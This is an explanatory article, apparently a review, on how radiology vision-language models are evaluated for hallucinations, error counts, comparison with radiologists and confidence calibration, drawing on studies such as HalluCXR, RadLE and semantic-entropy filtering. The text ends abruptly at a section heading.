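The first three sets contain chest radiograph reports. This comparison does not include label-based F1, but Baharoon and colleagues found values of 0.18 to 0.46 for that metric and 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON on parts of ReXVal.

RadMatch's developers ran this comparison, and RadMatch's lead is smaller than it appears. Some examinations produce more errors than others whichever model writes the report, and detecting this raises a measure's score. When they compared only reports on the same examination, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert fell from 0.27 to 0.10. Asking the same language model for the number of significant errors worked about as well as the three-step method, scoring 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert. The main benefit of the three steps is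 that they produce a list of errors a person can check.

Three radiologists checked such lists for 60 reports. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors but upheld only 75 of the 100 that RadMatch had marked as significant. They could see the program's decisions while they worked, which probably raised their agreement with it.

A measure can rank reports well and still get the number of errors wrong. On RadEvalExpert, radiologists counted an average of 3.94 significant errors per report, while RadMatch counted 2.18. The count also depends on which language model is the judge. On the same ReXVal reports, the average was 1.40 errors per report with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 1.62 with GPT-4.1. These measures are therefore suitable for comparing two systems when the same model judges both, but they don't give a system's true error rate.

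### Six models and 15,408 answers

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 frontal radiographs of 220 MIMIC-CXR patients. Each model answered three prompts per image, for a total of 15,408 answers. One prompt asked for all visible findings, one for a differential diagnosis (a list of possible causes), and one whether a named finding was present. A program searched each answer for 12 findings, allowed for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the result with labels derived from the radiology reports. An answer counted as a hallucination if it had at least one fabrication or omission.

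| Model | All answers with an error | Describe findings | Differential diagnosis | Yes or no | Balanced accuracy, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 81.7% | 98.8% | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 86.9% | 96.5% | 29.8% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 95.7% | 97.2% | 20.8% | 52.7% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 33.9% | – |
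| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 83.2% | 98.8% | 65.0% | 54.8% |

BiomedCLIP has the lowest overall rate. It compares the image with a list of labels and returns those that fit well enough, rather than writing text. Among the models that write their own answers, rates range from 67.1% to 82.3%.

These rates are alarmingly high, but they depend heavily on how errors are counted. Omissions made up 30% of all errors and fabrications 50%, so "hallucination" here covers much more than invented findings. Each answer also covers 12 findings, and an error on any one makes the whole answer count as wrong. A system that judged each finding correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would still make at least one error in 72% of its answers (1 − 0.9¹²).

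The differential diagnosis prompt raises the rates further because it encourages speculation. Pneumonia is a reasonable possible cause of the invented patient's breathlessness and fever, but the program would count it as a fabrication because her radiograph does not show it. Five models have rates above 96%, so this part of the test measures the effect of the prompt more than how well the models read images. The first prompt is much closer to ordinary reporting.

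The yes-or-no results are misleading in the other direction. The finding was absent in 21% of these questions, so a model that always answered yes would have a 21% error rate. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, the two apparent leaders, had almost exactly that error rate, and their balanced accuracies were close to 50%. GPT-5.1 made more errors but distinguished present from absent findings far better. Wang and Li recommend yes-or-no questions as the easiest protection against hallucinations, since error rates were 18 to 75 percentage points lower than with the open prompt. Much of that drop probably comes from checking one finding instead of 12, and some from models that answer yes by default.

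### Errors on normal radiographs and rare findings

Wang and Li also report that errors on normal radiographs were the most likely to be severe, with 51.9% given the highest severity grade, against 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because an answer about a normal image cannot omit a finding, and the researchers' example of the highest grade is a pneumothorax invented on a normal image.

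The pattern is different for the share of answers with a severe error, which was highest on normal images only for Gemini 3 Flash, at 66.7%. Qwen2-VL made severe errors in 55.2% of its answers about normal images and 86.6% of those about images with a single finding. Still, the five models that write text made an error in 43% to 89% of their answers about normal images, so healthy patients are at real risk of a false diagnosis.

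The models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones. They fabricated lung opacity most often (29.6%), followed by pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). They missed 79.8% of widened central chest outlines, 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraxes. Wang and Li suggest that the models learned from their training data how common each finding is. The omission rates are imprecise because only 30 radiographs had a widened central chest outline, 18 a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax. The program may also have missed some correct mentions of a widened outline, because the labels call it "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a phrase few people would use. Even so, the pneumothorax rate is worrying because a missed pneumothorax can be fatal.

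Errors in the MIMIC-CXR labels, such as those Rafferty and Rajan found, affect all of these figures, because a wrong label can make a correct answer count as an error. When Wang and Li counted uncertain labels as negative, the rates rose by at most 1.6 points. That check does not cover definite labels that are wrong.

Two of the study's co-authors, who were trained in clinical informatics rather than radiology, annotated 250 answers to validate the program. The program's judgments of the text agreed closely with theirs (Cohen's kappa of 0.870), but a radiologist who looked at the images might have found different errors.

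### How a judge can have an F1 of 0.907 and a kappa of 0.150

To grade the severity and type of errors, Wang and Li used a Gemini model as a judge. It received the labels, the radiologist's report and the VLM's answer. On 210 answers, its verdicts compared with the annotators' as follows:

| | Annotators found an error | Annotators found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge found an error | 171 | 34 | 205 |
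| Judge found none | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 172 | 38 | 210 |

F1 ignores the four answers that both sides considered free of errors:

F1 = 2 × 171 ÷ (2 × 171 + 34 + 1) = 0.907.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement. The judge and the annotators agreed on 175 of 210 answers, or 83.3%. But the annotators found errors in 81.9% of the answers and the judge in 97.6%, so two graders with these habits would agree on 80.4% even if neither had read anything. Kappa is therefore

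κ = (0.833 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.15.

A judge that found an error in every answer would have an F1 of 0.90 and a kappa of 0. The high F1 mostly reflects how common errors were in the sample.

This imbalance partly explains the low kappa, since kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category. Wang and Li call the low kappa an artefact of the imbalance, but the judge's specificity, which does not depend on how common errors are, was also low. Of the 38 answers that the annotators considered error-free, the judge rated only four that way, a specificity of 10.5%. Its balanced accuracy was about 55%.

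The keyword program produced the overall rates of 61.9% to 82.3%, so they don't depend on this judge, but the severity results do. Wang and Li report that between 36.4% and 80.2% of answers had a clinically dangerous error, and only the figure for GPT-5.1 comes from the keyword program. They also report that the judge's severity grades were within one point of the annotators' for 97.1% of answers, but the scale has only three grades, so a judge that always chose the middle one would reach 100%.

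The judge also graded the answers of Gemini 3 Flash, a model from its own family, which could have biased the comparison. A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with it on 97.4% of the answers both had graded, but two judges that find errors in nearly every answer will agree on most of them. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should validate it on a sample with plenty of error-free reports and publish the judge's specificity.

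### Response length as a warning sign

In HalluCXR, answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for answers without one. Wang and Li therefore suggest having a person review long answers. A cutoff of 745 characters would catch 68.7% of the answers with errors and flag 10.7% of those without. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.782 for predicting an error.

The prompts explain much of this. Differential diagnoses were long (1,876 characters on average) and nearly always had an error, while yes-or-no answers were short (299 characters) and usually had none. Within a single prompt, the AUROC was 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions of findings and 0.449, slightly worse than chance, for yes-or-no answers. Even the 0.789 may be inflated, because about two thirds of the error-free differential diagnoses came from BiomedCLIP, whose lists of labels average 128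 characters. Length therefore partly reflects which model wrote the answer.

Other data also suggest that a report's length is an unreliable guide to how many errors it contains. Corbière and colleagues compared word counts with radiologists' error counts and found a Kendall's tau of 0.59 on ReXVal, but only 0.24 on RadEvalExpert and 0.21 on RadPref. It was 0.02 on the CT reports, where the researchers had kept length roughly constant. CRIMSON also scored 0.24 on RadEvalExpert, so it did no better than word count on that set.

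A hospital that wants to use report length as a sign of possible errors should compare each report with the same model's usual reports for the same prompt. An unusually long report may be worth rechecking because each extra statement could be wrong. But limiting length would encourage omissions, and a short report can be dangerously incomplete.

### Voting among models

If different models invent different findings, a finding that several report is more likely to be real. Wang and Li tested this by counting how many of the six models mentioned each finding. The table converts their published rates into counts per answer. On average, 1.6 of the 12 findings were present.

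| Rule for accepting a finding | Invented findings per answer | Missed findings per answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model mentions it | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.439 |
| At least three models mention it | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.518 |
| Votes weighted by how well each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.563 |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.534 |

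The last rule cut fabrications by 84.8%, the largest reduction. But the baseline was accepting every finding that any of the six models mentioned, which is worse than what most hospitals would do. The comparison that matters to a buyer is with the best single model, and that reduction would be smaller.

The same rule also raised the share of missed findings from 12.4% to 51.9%. The loss could be worse for rare findings, since a vote of three would discard a pneumothorax that only one model detects. Accepting urgent findings from any single model and requiring several votes for the rest might limit the harm, although Wang and Li did not test this.

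Three models (BiomedCLIP, Gemini 3 Flash and InternVL2) did almost as well as six at half the cost, which suggests that adding more similar models helps little. Voting also cannot remove errors that the models share. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT were wrong on largely the same answers, with a correlation of 0.82.

### Chest radiograph models and an all-normal report

Developers have built several models specifically to write chest radiograph reports. An early comparison comes from Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MedVH*, who tested eight models from the period of GPT-4V, so the scores are now history. For reports on 200 MIMIC-CXR images, they measured fabrication with

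CHAIR = findings mentioned but absent from the labels ÷ all findings mentioned.

CheXagent, a chest radiograph model, did best, with a CHAIR of 0.461 and an F1 of 0.506, compared with 0.665 and 0.338 for GPT-4V. CHAIR doesn't count omissions, so a model that reports only one obvious finding can score a perfect 0. Evaluations should always pair CHAIR with a measure of missed findings.

The other five tasks in MedVH used questions, some of them misleading. When the image did not fit the question, GPT-4V flagged the mismatch 97.8% of the time and CheXagent 15.4%. Gu and colleagues conclude that medical models are often more prone to hallucination than general ones. But the other two general models flagged only 1.4% and 2.4% of the wrong images, fewer than every medical model, so only GPT-4V's result supports that conclusion on this task. CheXagent also rejected 96.4% of the wrong answers that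 the researchers suggested to it, but it rejected 76.8% of the correct ones too, so the first figure alone overstates its ability to tell them apart.

Corbière and colleagues tested ten newer chest radiograph models against a control, a fixed report that calls every radiograph normal. It serves the same purpose as the constant answers in a yes-or-no test. The table gives the significant errors per report that RadMatch counted for some of the models on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR examinations.

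| Report written by | Missed or contradicted findings | Unsupported or misstated findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| MAIRA-2 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| Fixed normal report | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 1.78 | 0.84 | 2.62 |
| Blank page | 2.86 | 0 | 2.86 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |

Only three of the ten models had significantly fewer errors than the fixed normal report. MedGemma 27B had more errors than a blank page, because its unsupported findings outnumbered the real ones it identified. The fixed report is still not a safe substitute for any of the models, because it misses nearly every abnormality. On a second collection of mostly normal radiographs, no model did significantly better than the fixed report. A hospital with many healthy patients should therefore include such a report in its own tests.

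The reference reports probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the reports omit some visible findings and mention changes from earlier images that the models never received.

### When radiologists grade the reports

Few developers ask radiologists to count the errors in generated reports. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review of 14 models, found human evaluations of only four. One of them is Flamingo-CXR, a chest radiograph model introduced in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023).

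The results for Flamingo-CXR depend on whether graders compared reports or counted errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, reports that at least half of the graders rated the generated report as equal to or better than the original in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another. When graders counted errors, the review of 14 models reports 0.29 clinically significant errors per generated report and 0.10 per original one. Both results can be true because generated reports can match the originals on easy cases and still contain serious errors on difficult ones, so a preference score can't replace an error count.

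Graders can also disagree with the original report. In one case listed as an error made only by Flamingo-CXR, the model's report described the heart size as at the upper limit of normal, while the original report described marked enlargement. The grader's correction, that the heart only looked large because of the patient's position and the imaging technique, also contradicts the original report.

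*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) compared five report generators more strictly, using emergency department radiographs. It used RADPEER, a scale radiologists use to review each other's work. The worst grade, 3b, marks a mistake that a radiologist should usually avoid and that is likely to affect the patient. The study recorded hallucinations separately.

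| Source of the report | Grade 3b | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | – |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 11.0% |

AIRead's reports received the worst grade less often than the radiologists' did, so a generated report can be better than a human one under some conditions. But the radiologists' reports had little room for minor findings. The journal version, *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, gives their median length as five words. CT scans confirmed the findings in the published examples, and CT can reveal disease that a radiograph barely shows.

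A model that writes long reports is not necessarily less reliable than one that writes short ones. MedGemma's reports had a median length of 275 words and a hallucination rate of 5.4%, while MAIRA-2's had a median of 19 words and a rate of 17.4%.

All five generators date from 2025 or earlier. The closest equivalent for newer models is the review by Corbière and colleagues, where the radiologists' final count was 88 significant errors in 60 reports. Only 12 of those reports were on chest radiographs, some were fixed normal reports, and the reviewers compared texts rather than images. Radiologist-graded error counts on chest radiographs still seem to be missing for the frontier models of 2026.

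### The error rate of human reports

There is no single error rate for human-written reports to use as a comparison. The originals in the Flamingo-CXR evaluation averaged 0.10 significant errors each, and 13.9% of the emergency department reports received the worst grade. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites error rates as high as 15% to 20% in busy hospitals, with 3% to 5% of those errors posing a real risk of delay or harm, or at most about one risky error per 100 reports. These figures differ more than tenfold, mainly because the studies define serious errors differently, but also because their cases differ.

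A generated report can therefore look safe or dangerous depending on which figure for human reports a vendor compares it with. The comparison is fair only if the same people grade both kinds of report by the same rules. The systematic review describes one large study that did this, in which graders accepted 70.5% of generated preliminary reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They found missed findings in 18.5% of the generated reports and 17.8% of the radiologists'. These differences are small compared with the rates themselves, so grading only the generated reports would have given a much bleaker impression.

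A hospital can copy this design by mixing its own past reports with generated ones on the same images. It should remove signs of who wrote each report, although the writing style may still reveal some sources, and have at least two radiologists grade the reports with the image in view. The radiologists should record fabrications, omissions, wrong sides and wrong severity separately, and mark which errors would have changed the patient's care. Once the hospital has checked an automatic measure against these grades, it can use that measure to screen the thousands of reports that nobody has time to read.

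## Comparing accuracy and confidence with radiologists

A system that makes more mistakes than a radiologist can still be useful if it flags the cases it can't handle. Suppose the VLM had reported to the invented patient's doctor that it could not distinguish her effusion from a consolidation. A radiologist would have looked at the image, and nobody would have started antibiotics based on the VLM's reading. A comparison with radiologists should therefore measure both accuracy and how well confidence matches accuracy, for the VLM and the radiologists alike.

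### The standing in 2026

Radiologists still do better than the best models on hard cases, although the gap in plain accuracy has nearly closed. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer at high confidence earned full points, a wrong one at high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

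The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the models, almost level with the radiologists, so its confidence ratings must have put it behind Claude Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best handover score, which combines the reliability of the answers a model gives on its own, the share of cases it answers and its success in passing uncertain ones to a radiologist.

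Open-weight models and medical models did much worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. This matters to hospitals that prefer an open medical model because they can run it on their own computers. According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less.

Two models can get the same total score with very different numbers of errors. A model that answered every case at full confidence, with 138 right and 62 wrong, would score 760. A model that answered 76 cases correctly at full confidence and said "I don't know" to the other 124 would also score 760. The first would give 62 patients a confident wrong diagnosis, while the second would leave most of the cases to radiologists. A buyer should ask for the number of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, and the number of cases declined.

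The leading models in this ranking date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since been released, so the gap may have narrowed. The CRASH Lab plans to add new models and publish a full paper.

### The original 50 cases

The original test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025), from September 2025, measured only accuracy. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions contributed difficult cases, and two radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 radiographs. Each case had a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, and nobody received a patient history. The prompt required one specific diagnosis and prohibited any statement of uncertainty, so a model without a clear answer had to guess. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

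Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested a new model on the same cases with the same prompt.

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Four radiologists, average | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, API (November 2025) | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, website (November 2025) | 51% |
| Four radiology trainees, average | 45% |
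| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

Accuracy rose from about 30% to 57% between two generations of models, so results from 2025 are a poor guide to current accuracy. It is less certain that Gemini 3.0 Pro surpassed the trainees. With 50 cases, the 95% interval for its score of 57% runs from roughly 43% to 70%, which includes the trainees' 45%. The trainees' score is also in doubt, because their published scores for CT, MRI and radiographs average 56%. Either those figures or the overall 45% must be wrong. If the higher figure is right, the model only equalled the trainees.

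More reasoning time barely improved GPT-5's accuracy. Through the API, it scored 25% at low reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, although its average response time rose from 10 seconds to 66. Longer reasoning can't recover details that the model failed to extract from the image.

Datta and colleagues ran each model three times and measured how well the scores agreed. GPT-5 had an average kappa of 0.64, and Claude Opus 4.1 had a kappa of about zero. Claude's kappa is weak evidence about its consistency, because nearly all of its scores were zero. The measure also compares scores, not the diagnoses themselves, so two different wrong diagnoses count as agreement. GPT-5's diagnoses may therefore have varied more than its kappa suggests.

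The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into types:

- Perceptual errors include omissions, fabrications and findings in the wrong place. GPT-5 missed a ureterocele (a swelling at the lower end of the tube from the kidney), invented cysts in both kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease.
- Interpretive errors start from a correct observation. GPT-5 noticed a raised collarbone, which pointed to a dislocation at the top of the shoulder blade, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder.
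- Communication errors are contradictions between the findings and the conclusion. GPT-5 described a narrow heart and low diaphragms, signs of overinflated lungs, and then called the chest radiograph normal.

These types of error need different remedies. A program can compare a model's findings with its conclusion and flag a contradiction, but no check on the text will reveal a missed ureterocele. Datta and colleagues consider perceptual errors the main problem, although they give examples rather than counts.

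### Hard cases, routine lists and examinations

The same system can look far less accurate than a radiologist or nearly as accurate, depending on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose a radiologist reads 97% of easy radiographs and 80% of hard ones correctly, while a system reads 95% and 30% correctly. The table compares them on three hypothetical sets.

| Test set | Share of hard cases | Radiologist | System | Gap |
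|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of hard cases | 100% | 80.0% | 30.0% | 50.0 points |
| Examination | 50% | 88.5% | 62.5% | 26.0 points |
| Routine list | 10% | 95.3% | 88.5% | 6.8 points |

All three results are correct. The routine list is the one that predicts errors in daily use, and even its small gap would mean about 14 extra errors a day in a hospital that takes 200 radiographs daily. But a sample of 200 routine cases would contain only about 20 hard ones, too few to show whether the system's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. A hospital needs consecutive cases from its own list to estimate the error rate, plus an extra set of hard cases to test the system's confidence.

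Every case in the original RadLE has a disease, so it also can't measure false alarms, the main weakness of the systems in the swap audit. To estimate how often a system raises false alarms, a hospital should test it on cases that include healthy patients in about the proportion the hospital sees.

Models tend to look better on examinations. Hou and colleagues, cited by Datta and colleagues, found that OpenAI's o1 model answered 59% of the RSNA's Case of the Day questions correctly, which was not statistically different from expert radiologists' accuracy. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that harrison.ai's radiology model was the only system in the company's own comparison to reach the pass standard of a simulated FRCR, the British specialist examination for radiologists. A pass shows that the model has skills examiners value, but not how it would do on a night's worth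 of emergency radiographs, most of them routine and some badly positioned.

Examination scores also depend on format. The company's RadBench test has 497 questions about 105 X-ray cases, and 378 of the questions offer fixed answers. When the company scored the findings and diagnoses in free-text answers, Claude Opus 4.7 came last with 31.9%. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* suggests that the model's answers may have departed from the expected radiology format, in which case the score partly measures style.

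Some of the RadBench cases come from MedPix, a public teaching collection, so general models may have been trained on them. Datta and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their cases private and running reverse image searches to check that the images were not already public.

### Choosing the people to compare with

Evaluators should compare a system with the people whose work it would replace or check. An emergency department without a radiologist at night should compare the system with its emergency doctors as well as with radiologists. VALID's comparison with ward doctors measures something different from RadLE's comparison with radiologists.

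The system should be compared with several radiologists rather than one, because individuals differ. Results from four radiologists can give a rough average but little information about how much radiologists vary. Testers should also decide in advance whether the system has to match a typical radiologist or a panel that discusses each case, since a panel is usually more accurate than its members are individually.

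The radiologists and the system should receive the same information. Datta and colleagues gave everyone one image without a history, which is fair but unlike ordinary work. In practice, a radiologist reading the invented patient's image would also have the patient's history, both views and any earlier radiographs. If the system will have these too, the test should include them.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether models and radiologists get the same cases wrong. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) compares successive models with expert neuroradiologists question by question, since better average scores need not mean that models are becoming more like experts. If a system and a radiologist each read 90% of cases correctly but fail on different patients, each can catch the other's errors, whereas a second reading by the system adds nothing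 if they fail on the same patients.

### Where the visual information is lost

Several tests suggest that visual perception limits current systems more than medical knowledge or reasoning does. *ABRA* (2026) tests AI agents that operate radiology viewing software. In one condition, the agents received the findings and only had to enter them correctly. In the other, they had to read the images themselves.

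| Task | Findings supplied | Agent reads the images |
|---|---|---|
| Marking findings on the image | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Assigning a BI-RADS category (a scale of suspicion for breast cancer) | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.12 to 0.64 |

The eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could operate the software but rarely found what they were supposed to mark. The supplied findings contained most of the answer, so the high scores show only that the models could relay it. Some of the smaller models altered findings they should have copied.

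*Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used probes to locate the loss inside 14 open medical VLMs. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the diagnosis from the numbers in one layer of a model, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe does well, that layer still contains the information needed for the diagnosis. The study placed probes along the whole path from the vision encoder through the projector to the backbone, and compared their results with the models' written answers. The tasks were breast cancer on ultrasound, COVID-19 on CT and pneumonia on children's chest radiographs.

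Accuracy was almost the same before and after the projector, even though the paper lists loss in the projector among its four kinds of failure. The encoders and backbones varied much more. In some backbones, accuracy dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered, while in others it declined gradually. The written answer also seldom matched what the probe could extract from the last layer, so a model could give the wrong answer even when that layer contained the right information.

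The clearest evidence of a weak encoder comes from the chest radiographs. The researchers fine-tuned two VLMs on the pneumonia task, put a probe on each encoder, and separately trained each encoder as an ordinary image classifier.

| | Fine-tuned VLM | Probe on the encoder | Encoder trained as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL | 73.7% | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 70.0% | 69.9% | 85.2% |

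The radiographs therefore contained information that the encoders could learn to extract, but had not learned to as parts of a VLM. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards predicting the next word correctly rather than making the correct diagnosis. For a fixed question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, this is a good reason to use a dedicated classifier.

Accuracy alone overstates how well the VLMs performed. The fine-tuned MedGemma 4B had an accuracy of 70.5% and an F1 of 80.9, which together imply that it correctly labeled 62.5% of the test images as pneumonia and only 8.0% as normal. Pneumonia accounts for 62.5% of the collection's standard test set, so the model apparently flagged every child with pneumonia, but also flagged nearly four fifths of the healthy children as having pneumonia. Its balanced accuracy was about 61%.

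Medical training did little to fix this. After the same fine-tuning, five medical models had average accuracies between 1.7% lower and 1.4% higher than the general models they came from.

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues offer a reason for the losses in the backbone. A language model processes tokens in order, and each token can draw only on those before it. When the image comes before the question, the backbone processes the image tokens without any information from the question. If this is the cause, putting the question first might help, and a hospital can easily try that.

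These results are from fairly small open models, and all the chest radiographs came from young children at one hospital. A probe also shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

### Measuring calibration

A system that can't see a finding could still be safe if it stated low confidence whenever it was unsure. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right.

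The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a system answers 100 questions about chest radiographs.

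| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.150 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 65% | | 0.200 |

On average, the system's stated confidence is 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy. It is overconfident in every confidence bin, and the gap is largest for the answers a busy doctor is least likely to check.

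In HalluCXR, Wang and Li found calibration errors ranging from 0.113 to 0.725. A model that always claimed 90% confidence and was right 17.5% of the time would have an error of 0.725. Stating confidence that far above accuracy is worse than stating none, because it encourages a doctor to accept answers that are mostly wrong.

Besides ECE, testers should measure whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, for example with AUROC. If the system in the table stated 65% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone choose which answers to check.

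Small samples inflate the ECE as well. In a bin of ten answers at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated system would show an average gap of about 10 points between confidence and accuracy by chance. A few hundred answers divided into five bins give a more reliable estimate than the same answers divided into twenty.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

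where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. It rewards honesty. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. The RadLE 2.0 points may not have this property. A full-confidence answer with a probability *p* of being right earns, on average, 2*p* − 1 times the maximum. If lower confidence levels reduce the gain and the loss equally, the best strategy is to claim full confidence whenever *p* is above 50% and otherwise say "I don't know". Such a rule tests whether a model knows which answers are better than a coin toss, but not whether its 70% means 70%.

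People are not perfectly calibrated either. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. On difficult X-rays, professionals were right about 37% of the time but remained very confident. If the 80% in the headline is their average confidence on those cases, the gap was 43 points. Testers who compare a model with radiologists should therefore ask the radiologists for their confidence too, rather than assume it matches their accuracy.

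The simplest way to get a confidence value from a VLM is to ask for one, as RadLE 2.0 does, but the model generates that number the same way as the rest of its text. Some systems also provide the probability of each word. Microsoft points out that a model that writes its diagnosis as free text gives no probability for the diagnosis itself, so a hospital can't make the model more sensitive for screening or more specific for confirmation. Microsoft's CARE-X model adds classifier outputs that share the VLM's internal representation and give a calibrated score with an adjustable threshold. A hospital should still check that calibration on its own patients, because scores calibrated for one hospital's case mix may not be accurate for another's.

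### Asking the same question fifteen times

When a closed model gives no usable probability, testers can estimate its uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly. Discrete semantic entropy (DSE) measures how much the answers vary. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tested DSE on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old models, in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*.

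They asked each question 15 times at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The model then compared its own answers in pairs and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "heart failure" and "cardiac failure" counted as one answer. The entropy is

DSE = −Σ *P*ᵢ log₁₀ *P*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. It is 0 if all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 if all 15 differ. Above a chosen threshold, the system abstains.

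Suppose nine of the system's answers for the invented patient are heart failure, four are pneumonia and two are a blood clot in the lung. The shares are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, and the DSE is 0.40. The system would answer under a threshold of 0.6 and abstain under the stricter threshold of 0.3.

With the strict threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered only 334 of the 706 questions. The threshold removed 262 of its 341 wrong answers and 110 of its 365 right ones. GPT-4.1 answered 499 questions. The paper's abstract gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on these as 63.8%, up from 54.8%, but combining the results for the two datasets gives 68.3%, so the abstract probably has two digits reversed.

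Much of the improvement came from the mix of questions that remained. Of the 706 questions, 375 asked only for the type of scan, imaging plane or organ, which are much easier to identify than a diagnosis. The table separates these questions from the rest, using the strict threshold.

| Questions | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, after filter | GPT-4.1, all | GPT-4.1, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan type, plane or organ (375) | 74.1% | 80.6% of 294 | 80.0% | 82.2% of 342 |
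| Abnormality (125) | 13.6% | 36.4% of 11 | 12.8% | 9.7% of 31 |
| Diagnosis of hospital images (206) | 34.0% | 48.3% of 29 | 34.5% | 45.2% of 126 |

Of the 334 questions GPT-4o still answered after filtering, 294 were easier ones that didn't concern an abnormality or a diagnosis. Simply refusing every question about abnormalities or diagnoses would have given nearly the same accuracy as the filter, 74.1%, while answering more questions (375). On the 331 questions about abnormalities and diagnoses, the filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26% to 45% but left it answering only 40. Wienholt and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, especially for detecting abnormalities.

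The thresholds also suit open questions better than yes-or-no ones. With only two possible answers, the DSE can't exceed 0.301, so the 0.6 threshold would never reject a yes-or-no answer. Even the strict filter would reject only an eight-to-seven split. If a model says "pneumothorax" nine times and "no pneumothorax" six times, the DSE is 0.29 and the answer passes. A hospital that uses the method for such questions should instead require a minimum majority, such as 14 matching answers out of 15.

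### Why consistent errors pass the filter

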